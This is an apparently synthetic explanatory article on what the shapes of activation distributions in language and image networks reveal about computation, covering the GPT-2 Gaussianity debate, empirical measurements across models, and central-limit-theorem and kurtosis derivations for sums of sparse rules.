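# What the shape of output and activation distributions reveals about how neural networks compute

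## What is the claim that a distribution's shape shows how a network computes?

Some researchers treat the shape of the distribution of a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes while turning an input into an output, as a clue to how the network works. A histogram of these numbers sometimes resembles a Gaussian, or bell curve, which drops towards zero very quickly on both sides. Other histograms have longer tails, meaning that extreme values are more common than in a Gaussian. Sums of many small, independent quantities tend to be Gaussian, so these researchers argue that a network that merely adds up many small rules of thumb should produce Gaussian histograms, and that a histogram of another shape is evidence against that picture.

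The argument took this form in 2023, in a discussion of GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 is a transformer, a network that cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this vector and adds to it twice, first through an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and then through a feedforward block, which processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. Each comparison gives a logit, that token's score as a candidate for the next one, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities.

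### The 2023 exchange

*Basic Facts about Language Model Internals* (2023), a post by Beren Millidge and Eric Winsor for the London AI safety company Conjecture, catalogued simple statistics of the GPT-2 models. They plotted histograms of GPT-2-medium's residual-stream values, pooled over a whole sequence of text, just after the first attention block and at layer 10. They described both histograms as "nearly Gaussian", with a few extreme outliers, and thought the near-Gaussian shape was partly to be expected from the central limit theorem. Roughly, the theorem is that a sum of many small independent random quantities is close to Gaussian under certain conditions, whatever the distributions of the individual quantities.

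The near-Gaussian shape puzzled Millidge and Winsor. Such thorough mixing should erase information, as it does in the theoretical limit of an infinitely wide network, and make neurons with one clear meaning hard to find. They could not explain how GPT-2 still keeps specific, detailed information. They made no claim about heuristics, and they warned that such statistics do not explain a network's behaviour, though they can narrow down what the network might be doing.

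The first plot shows a near-Gaussian shape after the first attention block. At this depth, the residual stream holds only a token vector, a position vector, and that block's output. The output is a weighted sum, so some mixing has taken place, but no feedforward block has run yet. The shape here can therefore hardly come from thousands of rules about language spread through the network.

In the post's histograms, the weights of GPT-2, the fixed numbers that the network acquired in training, also looked Gaussian. Millidge and Winsor then computed the singular values of the weight matrices, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches different directions. The singular values fell off as a power law, unlike those of a matrix of independent Gaussian numbers, so the two concluded that the weights were less Gaussian than they had first appeared. A histogram records how often each value occurs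 but not where in the matrix it occurs. Randomly shuffling the entries of a weight matrix would therefore leave its histogram unchanged but destroy what training had encoded in their arrangement.

Fabien Roger introduced the idea of heuristics in a comment under the post. He wrote that the curves were much less Gaussian than one would naively expect if language models were "a bunch of small independent heuristic". When he tried fitting curves in GeoGebra, he found that even with the outliers set aside, exponential decays fitted some of the plots well and Gaussians did not. He thought that the headlines were misleading and that the data was evidence against the heuristics view.

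Both sides offered little evidence. Roger reported no measure of how well either curve fitted, and another reader pointed out that the post included no test of Gaussianity.

One respondent accepted the longer tails but attributed them to a mixture of many Gaussians. They had once studied unrelated data that they first took for Gaussian with some oddities on the right, then suspected was a Student t distribution because of its wide tails, and finally recognised as a mixture. They argued that each natural class of cases gives its own Gaussian, and that because most of the classes have similar means, the pooled data look like one bell curve with fat tails and "outliers". On this view, the central limit theorem could hold within every class and the overall histogram would still not be Gaussian.

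Someone objected that summing enough Gaussians can approximate any distribution. This is true of mixtures, in which each value comes from one of several Gaussians and the densities are added, but not of sums of independent Gaussian variables, which are always Gaussian. University of Edinburgh's *Mixture models*, a set of teaching notes, makes the same point about mixtures for any reasonable density. The objector added that the plots did not look like a mixture of only a few Gaussians. The reply was that they could, if the means were close together compared with the spreads, and that the Student t distribution is itself a mixture of Gaussians with one mean and varying spreads. The mixture reply reconciles the tails with the many-heuristics view, but mixtures are flexible enough to reconcile almost any shape with it, so the shape alone doesn't support the view either.

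A third commenter suggested the logistic distribution as a better model, citing unpublished measurements in which the tails of activations fell somewhere between e^(−x²) and e^(−x), usually nearer the second. An activation measures a vector along some direction, and different directions in the residual stream gave quite different histograms. The commenter expected random directions to look more Gaussian, since each one mixes many coordinates, while directions read by neurons trained to activate only rarely often had two humps or a heavy skew. The commenter guessed, with low confidence, that facts about language have such lopsided distributions and that the model mirrors them because doing so is efficient, in which case the tails would reflect the text as much as the network that processes it.

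### The curves and how far apart they are

"Gaussian", "exponential" and "logistic" have exact meanings, and the distributions they name differ mostly far from the centre. In the table, x is the distance from the centre for the four symmetric curves. For the lognormal and the power law, x is the value itself. These two cover only positive numbers, so they suit magnitudes. The standard deviation is σ.

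| Distribution | Density | Excess kurtosis | Chance of a value more than 4σ from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | e^(−x²/2σ²) / (σ√(2π)) | 0 | 0.00006 |
| Logistic | e^(−x/s) / [s(1 + e^(−x/s))²], where σ = πs/√3 | 1.2 | 0.0014 |
| Laplace | e^(−x/b) / (2b), where σ = b√2 | 3 | 0.0035 |
| Student t with ν degrees of freedom | proportional to (1 + x²/ν)^(−(ν+1)/2) | 6/(ν − 4) for ν above 4 | 0.0036 for ν = 5 |
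| Lognormal | e^(−(ln x − μ)²/2τ²) / (xτ√(2π)) | about 111 for τ = 1 | 0.0099 for τ = 1 |
| Power law above a minimum m | αm^α / x^(α+1) | about 71 for α = 5 | 0.0094 for α = 5 |

Excess kurtosis summarizes the weight of the tails in one number. It is the average fourth power of the values' distances from the mean, divided by σ⁴, minus 3. The fourth power makes rare large values count heavily, and subtracting 3 gives a Gaussian an excess kurtosis of zero. For a Student t with four degrees of freedom or fewer, or a power law with α of 4 or less, the fourth moment is infinite, so no finite kurtosis exists. Kurtosis can still be computed for a sample from such a distribution, but it tends to keep growing with the sample size.

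The curves are easy to confuse near the middle. A Gaussian has 68% of its values within one standard deviation of the mean, a logistic 72% and a Laplace 76%, so a logistic looks like a bell curve on an ordinary plot. The tails differ much more. Among a million values, a Gaussian has about 60 beyond four standard deviations, a logistic about 1,400 and a Laplace about 3,500. Plotting the logarithm of the density makes this difference visible, because a Gaussian becomes a downward parabola and an exponential tail becomes a straight line.

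A Laplace and a Student t with five degrees of freedom have nearly the same share of values beyond four standard deviations. Beyond eight, the Laplace has about 12 values in a million and the Student t about 150. Strictly speaking, only the last three rows of the table are heavy-tailed, since their tails fall more slowly than any exponential, though many machine-learning papers use the term for anything with heavier tails than a Gaussian. The logistic and the Laplace both have exponential tails and differ mainly in that the logistic has a rounded top.

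### What the histogram ranges over

A histogram of activations can cover several different populations. We can label each activation in the residual stream by its coordinate *i*, token *t* of prompt *p*, and the training run *r* that produced the network. Any histogram holds some of these labels fixed and lets the others vary.

If only the prompt varies, the histogram shows how one quantity responds to different inputs. The argument about heuristics depends on this version, because whether a rule fires is supposed to depend on the input. If the token varies within a single text, the values are far from independent draws, because neighbouring tokens share most of their context. If the coordinate varies, the histogram shows how the entries of one vector are spread. Each entry is a different sum with different weights, so a bell curve across them tells us little about how any one entry varies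 from input to input. If the training run varies, with fresh random starting weights each time, the values come from the population that theorems about infinitely wide networks usually describe. Those theorems concern what networks of a certain design tend to do, and a single trained model is only one draw from that population.

Conjecture's plots pool values across both coordinates and tokens. GPT-2-medium has 1,024 coordinates per token and handles up to 1,024 tokens at a time, so one full sequence gives about a million numbers from a thousand different sums. Matt Levinson's follow-up, *Beyond Gaussian* (2024), also pooled values within each layer and found that logistic-type curves usually fitted best. In a later post, *Activation Magnitudes Matter On Their Own*, Levinson said he had simplified by ignoring dimension and treating each value in a vector as an independent draw.

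Pooling coordinates can produce long tails even when no single coordinate has them. Suppose half the coordinates follow a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and the other half a Gaussian with standard deviation 5. Each coordinate has an excess kurtosis of zero, but the pooled histogram has an excess kurtosis of about 2.6, close to the Laplace distribution's 3. Someone fitting curves to the histogram would correctly reject a Gaussian, but would learn nothing about how many rules feed into any single coordinate.

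### The two accounts

We can write an activation or logit Y as a sum, Y = C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ, where each C is the contribution of one part of the network on a given input. In the many-heuristics account, each contribution comes from a simple rule, the rules operate largely independently, and no single rule contributes much to Y. In the few-mechanisms account, a small number of parts, or one coherent algorithm, produce most of Y.

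Suppose a model is given the text "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and assigns "Paris" the highest logit. Under the many-heuristics account, one rule might raise every city name after the words "city of", another might favour European places, a third might respond to "Tower" and a fourth to anything French in the text. "Paris" has the highest logit because each rule adds a little to it, and removing any one rule would barely lower it. Under the few-mechanisms account, some part of the network recognises the Eiffel Tower, retrieves its location and writes that location into the residual stream, and the model could not produce the answer without that part.

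The accounts do not cover every possibility. One strong mechanism may work alongside a long tail of weak rules, and a single coherent algorithm may be spread over thousands of neurons. An unlimited number of simple rules can also reproduce any computation, so the many-heuristics account is empty unless someone defines what counts as a part. This problem also arises in practice. *Collection of some mech interp knowledge about transformers*, a set of informal research notes, describes a common experience in which a few components do not suffice to explain a behaviour, and researchers must keep adding more to slowly increase the share they can explain. The notes attribute this to researchers dividing the model into the wrong units, though it could also seem to support the many-heuristics account.

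"Many" is ambiguous as well. It may refer to how many parts exist in the network, to how many of them act on one particular input, or to how evenly the effect is shared among them. The last of these has a convenient measure, the effective number of contributions. Write vᵢ for the variance of the contribution Cᵢ, that is, how much it varies from input to input. Then

effective number = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ)² / (v₁² + v₂² + … + vₙ²).

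The effective number equals n when n contributions are equal, and it approaches 1 when a single contribution dominates. It can differ greatly from both the total number of neurons and the number that are active. Suppose a layer has 4,096 neurons, of which 1,000 contribute to a certain logit on a typical input. If one of those 1,000 accounts for half of the total variance and the other 999 split the rest equally, the effective number is about four. In how closely it approximates a Gaussian, the sum then behaves much more like a sum of a handful of terms than a sum of a thousand.

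### The inference, step by step

Roger's comment was a few sentences long and left most of its reasoning implicit. Written out, it runs as follows.

1. The activation or logit is a sum of contributions from many parts.
2. The contributions are independent of one another, or nearly so.
3. Each contribution is small beside the total.
4. By the central limit theorem, a sum that meets premises 1 to 3 has a nearly Gaussian distribution.
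5. The measured distribution is not nearly Gaussian.
6. Therefore at least one of premises 1 to 3 is false.

The logic is valid, but the argument also needs an assumption missing from the list, that the histogram collects repeated draws of the same sum under the same conditions. The mixture reply is an objection to this assumption. If the values come from different coordinates or different classes of text, premises 1 to 4 can all hold within each group while premise 5 holds for the pooled values.

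Premise 1 is true by construction for a coordinate of the residual stream, since each layer adds its output to the running vector. It is nearly true for a logit, except that GPT-2 rescales the final vector first. It fails for the output of a single neuron, which is a curved function of a sum, so even a Gaussian input produces a lopsided output.

The conclusion is also limited because step 6 leaves open which premise failed, and only a failure of premise 3 would favour a few dominant parts. Premise 2 could fail instead. If a thousand small rules all responded to French text, they would switch on together, and their sum would show a long tail on French passages even though no single rule mattered much. This would contradict the many-heuristics account's claim that the rules are independent, but the rules could still be small and numerous. The argument also doesn't work in reverse, because a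 Gaussian histogram could come from one dominant part with a Gaussian contribution rather than from many heuristics.

Roger spoke only of evidence, which is a weaker claim than the deduction above. An observation favours one account over another to the extent that it is more likely under the first. Suppose, purely for illustration, that few dominant mechanisms would produce a non-Gaussian histogram 95% of the time, and that many small heuristics would do so 80% of the time because of mixtures, correlated rules and the choice of direction. Someone who started with even odds would then put the probability of few mechanisms at about 54%. If the 80% were 20%, that probability would be about 83%. The strength of Roger's evidence therefore depends almost entirely on how often a sum of many small rules, inside a real network and on real text, would be non-Gaussian anyway.

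## What shapes have been measured inside networks?

Most measurements of activation shapes come from engineers who want to make models cheaper to run. Quantization, a common way to save memory, rounds every number in a network to one of a few levels. It works badly when a handful of values are far larger than the rest, because the levels must then span a huge range. Researchers therefore routinely plot histograms of activations and compute their kurtosis. They pool whatever values suit their purpose, and many judge the shape by eye, from a fitted curve drawn over the histogram.

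### The residual stream

*Sliding Networks* (Zhou and Bordelon, 2026) compared GPT-2's activations on two inputs. Each point in its plot gives one vector entry's standardised values on the two inputs, and an ellipse marks the region that would hold 95% of the points if they were Gaussian. The residual-stream values looked approximately Gaussian, but the values feeding the feedforward block's neurons did not. Because the inputs are fixed, the plot doesn't show how a single entry varies across many texts.

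Zhou and Bordelon also trained GPT-2 models and tracked what successive blocks add to the residual stream. If these additions were unrelated, the squared length of their total would roughly equal the sum of their squared lengths. After training, the total's squared length was substantially larger than that sum, because the additions tended to point the same way. This counts against the premise that the additions are independent, although the same result would occur if the blocks added to the stream in the same fixed direction on every input, even if their additions did not vary together.

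Architecture also affects the shape of activations. Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2026), in *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers*, trained transformers with and without residual connections, the direct paths that carry the running vector past each block. They computed excess kurtosis, which is zero for a Gaussian, at each layer of 24-layer models. During training, the standard models' activations developed tails heavier than a Gaussian's, while the residual-free models' excess kurtosis stayed near zero across the layers. The residual-free models needed a special initialisation and optimiser, but they scored comparably on eight language tasks, so a model can reach similar competence without heavy tails.

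In some transformers, the tails of the activation distribution become extreme. *Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization* (2026) reports a kurtosis of 271 by layer 11, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. The top 1% of coordinates accounted for 15% of the total squared activation at the embedding layer, where tokens first become vectors, and 55% at layer 11. A small set of coordinates therefore dominates the pooled histogram.

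Other recent histograms look much more like a bell curve. In *Expected Attention*, Devoto, Jeblick and Jégou (2025) plotted residual-stream vectors from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B, three openly available language models from Meta, Alibaba and Google. They overlaid the best-fitting Gaussian and judged the values to be mostly single-peaked and roughly Gaussian, apart from a few heavy-tailed outliers.

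In *DartQuant*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion about close relatives of the Llama model. They took 1,000 activation samples from each of five Llama 2 and Llama 3 models and described the distribution as close to a Laplace. But the excess kurtosis they measured ranged from 37 in Llama 3 70B to 245 in Llama 2 70B, compared with 3 for a Laplace. The far tails are much heavier than a Laplace's, so their description fits the bulk of the histogram at best.

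Earlier work on smaller models shows when the non-Gaussian shape appears. Conjecture's *Basic facts about language models during training* examines Pythia models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters, using copies that the research group EleutherAI saved throughout training. Animated histograms show that, at every model size, the distribution of residual stream activations starts roughly Gaussian and becomes close to logistic within the first few thousand of about 140,000 training steps. Nothing the models learn after that is needed to produce the logistic shape.

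The feedforward weights changed shape over the same early period, but the weights that form attention's queries, keys and values changed at about step 20,000. Attention's output weights stayed mostly Gaussian throughout. The residual stream also developed outliers too large to be ordinary draws even from a heavy-tailed distribution. In the same post, Conjecture revised its description of GPT-2's activations from nearly Gaussian to somewhere between logistic and Gaussian.

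In 2024, Matt Levinson made the most systematic comparison of fitted distributions. He had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 200 sentences for each of 120 combinations of a subject and an attribute, such as an angry tone or the Japanese language. He ran the sentences through three GPT-2 and three Pythia models, pooled the residual-stream values for each combination at each layer, and fitted a range of distributions to every pool. In the Pythia models, the best fit was the logistic or one of two similar distributions in 85% of cases, and a Student t with between 2 and 3.7 degrees of freedom in another 7.4%.

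The results for GPT-2 were more mixed. A Student t distribution with few degrees of freedom fitted best in 37% of cases, and logistic-type curves fitted best in about two-thirds of the rest. Two models that do the same job in much the same way can therefore produce distributions with different tail weights. Levinson also found small secondary peaks on both sides of the main one, clearest for Japanese sentences, and an almost perfectly symmetrical two-humped histogram in the last layer of the smallest Pythia model. A single bell-shaped curve has neither feature, however long its tails.

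### Inside the blocks

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) looked at single neurons in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. The histogram of their example, a neuron in layer 22, has a sharp peak at zero and long tails on both sides. A mixture of Laplace curves fitted it better than a Gaussian, and they describe the same general shape for neurons in this kind of feedforward block. The histogram shows one neuron's values across different inputs, which is what the argument about heuristics requires.

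Each such neuron multiplies two numbers, both computed from the residual stream. One passes through a curved function and acts as a gate, and the other can have either sign. Large activations occur mostly when the gate is open, and the sign of the second number determines which tail they fall in. Shabalin and Piotrowski worked out that the neuron is selective for a different direction of the residual stream in each tail, so they treat the two tails as separate features.

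They also tested how much the tails matter to the model's predictions. On each token, they kept only the few dozen largest activations among a layer's 10,240 neurons and set the others to zero. The pruned model predicted poorly until they trained a linear correction to each layer's output. Its predictions then came closer to the original model's than those of transcoders, which are sparse, learned substitutes for feedforward blocks. The largest activations evidently carry much of what the model uses, but the need for a correction suggests that the small ones together have some effect.

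Attention blocks contain vectors with a different shape. A token's query is a vector that the model compares with the keys of earlier tokens to decide how much to draw from each. Devoto and colleagues found clearly Gaussian-like queries in their three models, again from histograms with a fitted curve. They then built a compression method on this finding. If future queries are Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, the average unnormalised attention to a key k is

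exp(μᵀk/√d + kᵀΣk/2d),

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. With statistics from the first 1,000 tokens of a 5,000-token text, attention scores predicted in this way correlated strongly with the real ones. That supports the Gaussian as a working approximation. It is a weak test of the tails, because a formula can put keys in roughly the right order while misjudging rare, extreme queries.

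The finding that activations have different shapes at different places in the same network goes back to *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a method called TEAL. The researchers ran Llama 3 8B on web text and drew histograms of activations at four points in each of blocks 8, 16 and 24. The vectors entering attention and feedforward layers looked Gaussian, while the intermediate values within those layers looked Laplacian. The researchers overlaid the best-fitting curve of each type, called the resemblance qualitative, and did not try to explain it.

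TEAL exploits the peak at zero by deleting the smallest activations. Liu and colleagues measured the damage by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Llama 3 8B's perplexity rose from 5.87 to 5.94 when they removed 25% of the activations, and to 6.67 at 50%. The smaller half of the values holds only about 3% of the sum of the squares in a Laplace distribution and about 7% in a Gaussian, so deleting it would remove little of the signal in either case. TEAL's success is therefore little evidence that the activations have one shape rather than the other, or that a few large activations account for nearly all of the computation. It is even less evidence about whether the network uses many heuristics or few mechanisms.

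### Image networks

Researchers know both the activation histogram and the function of neuron 3b:379 in the image classifier InceptionV1 in detail. The neuron detects curves at a particular orientation. When researchers generated images to excite it as strongly as possible, they always got curves. Simple drawings of curves at the right angle raised its activation up to 24 standard deviations above average. One researcher sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations, and the images that excited the neuron strongly were reliably curves.

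On ordinary photographs, the neuron fires in just 11% of cases, and its value before the cut-off at zero averages about −200. The histogram of its positive values falls along a straight line when the vertical axis is logarithmic, so the tail is exponential.

The tail has this form because clear curves are rare in photographs. Most patches contain no curve at the neuron's preferred angle, a few contain a faint or imperfect one, and very few contain a clean one. The neuron applies the same function to every patch, so how often each activation occurs depends on how common each kind of patch is. The same neuron would produce a quite different histogram on a collection of drawn curves.

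Before the cut-off, the neuron's value is also a weighted sum of the activations of neurons in the previous layer, plus a constant. The weights and constant stay fixed as the input changes, yet the distribution of the sum is still far from Gaussian. Some of the neurons in the previous layer are themselves early curve detectors. A curve can excite these together, so their contributions to the sum are not independent.

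Chapman and Farvardin (2024), in *Why CNN Features Are not Gaussian*, surveyed image networks more broadly. They ran three convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, on four sets of images. For every filter, they fitted five curves to the non-zero activations and scored each curve by its divergence from the histogram of a separate test set. In layers after the first, the Gaussian fitted very poorly. Gamma and Weibull curves did best, though a symmetrical curve like the Gaussian is at a disadvantage when all the activations are positive.

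In a Weibull distribution, the chance of exceeding x is e^(−(θx)^k). A k of 2 gives tails that fall as fast as a Gaussian's, a k of 1 gives exponential tails, and a k below 1 gives heavy tails in the strict sense. Chapman and Farvardin fitted the top 1% of activations separately and reported that tails lengthened with depth until they were strictly heavy, but shortened again in the last layer on the two easiest image sets. They call θ the tail parameter, but their thresholds for it make sense only for 1/k, so the trend they report is more reliable than the exact boundary between heavy and lighter tails.

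Pairs of filters were nearly unrelated at ordinary activations but tended to reach extreme values together, so they were not independent in the tails. Removing the highest activations destroyed the networks' accuracy, whereas removing the lowest did little harm. Even clipping the highest activations reduced accuracy more than zeroing an equal number at random.

By contrast, the older paper *Filtered Batch Normalization* (2020) examined one randomly chosen filter in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, another image classifier. It described the filter's activations as Gaussian with rare but extremely large outliers. Some values in the network's final layers were 140 standard deviations from the mean.

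### Agreements and conflicts

| Location | Model | Reported shape | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, fixed inputs | GPT-2 | Approximately Gaussian | Zhou and Bordelon |
| Activations across layers | 24-layer transformers | Heavy-tailed with residual connections, near Gaussian without | Ji and colleagues |
| Activations at layer 11 | A transformer | Kurtosis of 271 (Gaussian: 3) | *Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization* |
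| Residual stream | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B, Gemma 3 12B | Roughly Gaussian with a few outliers | Devoto and colleagues |
| Pooled activations | Llama 2 and Llama 3 | Called near Laplace; excess kurtosis 37 to 245 | Shao and colleagues |
| Residual stream during training | Pythia | Gaussian, then close to logistic | Conjecture |
| Residual stream, by layer and type of text | Pythia and GPT-2 | Mostly logistic-type in Pythia; Student t in 37% of GPT-2 cases | Levinson |
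| Inputs to attention and feedforward layers | Llama 3 8B | Gaussian-like | Liu and colleagues |
| Intermediate values in those layers | Llama 3 8B | Laplace-like | Liu and colleagues |
| Queries | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B, Gemma 3 12B | Gaussian-like | Devoto and colleagues |
| Single feedforward neuron | Gemma 3 4B | Sharp peak at zero, long tails on both sides | Shabalin and Piotrowski |
| Curve neuron 3b:379 | InceptionV1 | Active in 11% of cases, with an exponential tail | Study of the neuron |
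| Filters, non-zero values | ResNet-18, ResNet-50, VGG-19 | Weibull or gamma, with longer tails in deeper layers | Chapman and Farvardin |
| One late filter | VGG-16 | Gaussian with rare, extreme outliers | *Filtered Batch Normalization* |

The findings agree most in the feedforward blocks, where GPT-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 all show clearly non-Gaussian values, whether researchers pool many neurons or follow one. This supports the argument against heuristics less strongly than it seems to, because a neuron's output is not a plain sum. The Gaussian-like queries don't contradict the Laplace-like values that Liu and colleagues found within attention, because these are different quantities.

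Reports conflict on the shape of the residual stream's distribution, which different researchers have called Gaussian, logistic or Laplace. Part of the disagreement comes from method. Levinson compared many curves, while Devoto and colleagues drew only a Gaussian over their histograms. A logistic curve would look much the same on an ordinary plot.

Outliers may explain much of the gap between the Gaussian-like histograms and the enormous kurtosis values. Llama 3 8B has 4,096 coordinates per token. If all but one were perfectly Gaussian and the last always sat 22 standard deviations from the centre, the pooled excess kurtosis would be about 45, close to the 44 that Shao and colleagues measured for this model. The real activations need not follow this pattern, but the example shows that data can look like a bell curve and still have a huge kurtosis. The outliers in GPT-2 are disputed, since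 Conjecture reported isolated ones but Levinson did not see them.

The two accounts of convolutional networks are also hard to compare. Chapman and Farvardin left out the zeros and averaged their scores over all the filters in a layer, whereas the VGG-16 result comes from a single filter, which may have been unusual.

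## When does adding many small contributions give a Gaussian?

Roger's argument relies on the informal statement of the central limit theorem, which doesn't define "small". The theorem requires each contribution to be small on nearly every input; being small on average across inputs isn't enough.

### The theorem and its conditions

Take an activation or logit Y = C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ and let the input vary. Subtract each contribution's average, so that every C has mean zero. Write vᵢ for the variance of Cᵢ and s for the standard deviation of Y. If the contributions are independent, s² = v₁ + … + vₙ. In 1922 Jarl Lindeberg proved that the distribution of Y/s approaches a standard Gaussian as n grows if the contributions are independent, have finite variances, and satisfy, for every ε above zero,

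(1/s²) Σ E[Cᵢ² · 1(|Cᵢ| > εs)] → 0.

E is the average over inputs, and 1(…) equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The expression is the share of the total variance that comes from individual contributions larger than ε standard deviations of the whole sum. With ε = 0.1, for example, cases where one rule moves Y by more than a tenth of its standard deviation must account for almost none of its variance.

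Lindeberg's condition is stricter than requiring every contribution to have a small share of the variance. Let n rules each fire on one input in n, and let a rule that fires add +1 or −1 at random. Each rule has a variance of 1/n and the total variance is 1, so each rule's share shrinks to zero as n grows. But a rule that fires moves Y by one standard deviation, so for ε = 0.5 Lindeberg's share is 100% however large n is, and the sum never becomes Gaussian. William Feller showed in 1935 that if every contribution's share of the variance shrinks to zero and Y/s still approaches a standard Gaussian, then Lindeberg's condition must hold.

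The theorem describes what happens as n grows without limit, whereas a trained network has a fixed number of parts. The Berry–Esseen theorem covers finite sums. For n independent contributions with the same distribution, scaled to have variance 1, let β be the average of |C|³. Then for every x,

|P(Y/√n ≤ x) − Φ(x)| ≤ Kβ/√n,

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard Gaussian falls below x and K is a constant. Mathematicians have spent decades on the smallest possible K. Carl-Gustav Esseen proved that it is at least 0.4097, and a value of 0.4690 is known to work for every n. He and Cheng (2026), in *The Berry-Esseen Constant Conjecture is Eventually True*, proved that Esseen's 0.4097 works for all sufficiently large n. Their explicit threshold has more than 43 quadrillion digits, so 0.4690 remains the figure to use for a network. When the contributions differ from one another, a similar bound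 holds with the sum of the E|Cᵢ|³ divided by s³ in place of β/√n, and a constant of 0.56.

For a thousand contributions that are each +1 or −1 with equal chance, β is 1, and the bound guarantees that no cumulative probability is off by more than about 0.015. That makes the Gaussian a good approximation near the middle but barely constrains the tails, where a Gaussian has only a 0.00006 chance of a value beyond four standard deviations. Reducing the guaranteed error to that size would take more than 50 million such contributions, while GPT-2-medium has only about 98,000 feedforward neurons. The true error is often far smaller than the bound. Even so, Roger's evidence came from the tails, and a somewhat long tail in a real histogram doesn't contradict the theorem.

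### What kurtosis adds up to

Excess kurtosis responds to exactly these tails, and for independent contributions it obeys a simple rule. Expand the fourth power of Y = C₁ + … + Cₙ and average over inputs. Any product in which some contribution appears only once, such as C₁³C₂, averages to zero, because the contributions are independent and have mean zero. Only two kinds of product remain, the fourth powers and the products of two squares:

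E[Y⁴] = Σ E[Cᵢ⁴] + 3 Σ vᵢvⱼ, with the second sum over all ordered pairs i ≠ j.

The sum over pairs equals (Σvᵢ)² − Σvᵢ². Write kᵢ for the excess kurtosis of Cᵢ, so that E[Cᵢ⁴] = (kᵢ + 3)vᵢ². Then the threes cancel, and

excess kurtosis of Y = Σ kᵢvᵢ² / (Σ vᵢ)².

Each contribution's excess kurtosis is weighted by the square of that contribution's share of the total variance, so a contribution with a tenth of the variance has a weight of a hundredth. If all the contributions have the same excess kurtosis k, the formula gives the sum an excess kurtosis of k divided by the effective number of contributions, (Σvᵢ)²/Σvᵢ².

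If 1,000 neurons make equal, Laplace-distributed contributions, their sum has an excess kurtosis of 0.003, and its histogram is indistinguishable from a Gaussian. If one neuron instead contributes half the variance, the effective number of contributions falls to about four and the excess kurtosis rises to about 0.75.

This rule can't determine the number of contributions from a histogram's excess kurtosis alone, because the contributions' own excess kurtosis is also unknown. A logistic histogram, with an excess kurtosis of 1.2, could come from an effective number of 2.5 with Laplace contributions, or from an effective number of 1,000 with contributions whose own excess kurtosis is 1,200. Positive and negative excess kurtoses can also cancel. A fair coin flip between +1 and −1 has an excess kurtosis of −2, so a sum of coin flips and long-tailed contributions can have an excess kurtosis of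 zero without being Gaussian. The derivation also requires independence, since contributions that vary together bring back terms that the expansion dropped.

### Many rules that rarely fire

An excess kurtosis of 1,200 sounds extreme for a single part of a network, yet a very plain rule has it. Let a rule fire on a fraction p of inputs and add +1 or −1 at random when it does. Its variance is p, and its average fourth power is also p, so its excess kurtosis is p/p² − 3 = 1/p − 3. For n independent rules of this kind, the kurtosis rule gives

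excess kurtosis of Y = (1/p − 3)/n, or about 1/(np) when p is small.

The product np is the average number of rules that fire on one input. Ten rules that each fire one time in 15 give an excess kurtosis of (15 − 3)/10 = 1.2. A thousand rules that each fire about one time in 1,200 also give 1.2, as do a million that each fire about one time in 1,200,000. In this setting, kurtosis depends on how many rules fire at once and hardly at all on how many exist.

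The Berry–Esseen bound on the error also depends on np. A sparse rule rescaled to variance 1 has β = 1/√p, so the bound is 0.469/√(np). It shrinks when more rules fire together, but stays the same if rules are added and each fires proportionally less often.

Rules of one fixed size are too simple to resemble a network. Their sum can only be a whole number, and with ten rules firing one time in 15 it is exactly zero for about half of all inputs, because no rule fires. The histogram is a row of spikes that happens to share its kurtosis with a logistic curve. A more realistic version lets the sizes vary. If a large number of rules fire rarely and independently, the number that fire on a given input closely follows a Poisson distribution, whose average we can call λ. Each firing then adds a random amount J with mean zero. Y now has a compound Poisson distribution, and

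excess kurtosis of Y = E[J⁴] / (λ E[J²]²).

This is 1/λ for a fixed size, as before, 3/λ for Gaussian sizes, and 6/λ for Laplace-distributed sizes. When the sizes are more uneven, more rules can act at once without the tails disappearing.

| Independent contributions | Number that exist | Average number active at once | Excess kurtosis of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed size, each fires 1 time in 15 | 10 | 0.67 | 1.2 |
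| Fixed size, each fires 1 time in 1,200 | 1,000 | 0.83 | 1.2 |
| Gaussian sizes, each fires 1 time in 400,000 | 1,000,000 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Laplace sizes, each fires 1 time in 200,000 | 1,000,000 | 5 | 1.2 |
| Fixed size, each fires 1 time in 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.007 |
| A single part with a logistic distribution | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |

The table also implies that only a handful of rules can be active together if the sum is to have logistic tails, unless their sizes are extremely uneven. Shabalin and Piotrowski had to keep a few dozen of Gemma 3 4B's 10,240 neurons per layer on each token. Forty independent contributions of equal size would give an excess kurtosis of only 0.025. To reach the logistic distribution's 1.2 with forty active, E[J⁴] would have to be 48 times E[J²]², compared with 6 times for a Laplace distribution. An explanation of a logistic histogram by rare heuristics alone must therefore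 include why so few of them, or such unequal ones, reach a given coordinate.

### Sums that settle on something other than a Gaussian

Sparse rules are one example of a much wider class. A distribution is infinitely divisible if, for every whole number n, it is the distribution of a sum of n independent parts with the same distribution. The Gaussian is infinitely divisible because a Gaussian with variance σ² is the distribution of a sum of n independent Gaussians with variance σ²/n. The logistic, Laplace, Student t, lognormal and power law above a minimum are also infinitely divisible.

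These distributions are the possible end points of adding up small things. *Stable Phase Retrieval for Spans of Independent Random Variables* (2026) uses the classical result, the Kolmogorov–Khintchine theorem. Consider a sequence of sums with more and more independent contributions, and require that each contribution become negligible on its own. In symbols, for every ε above zero,

maxᵢ P(|Cᵢ| ≥ ε) → 0.

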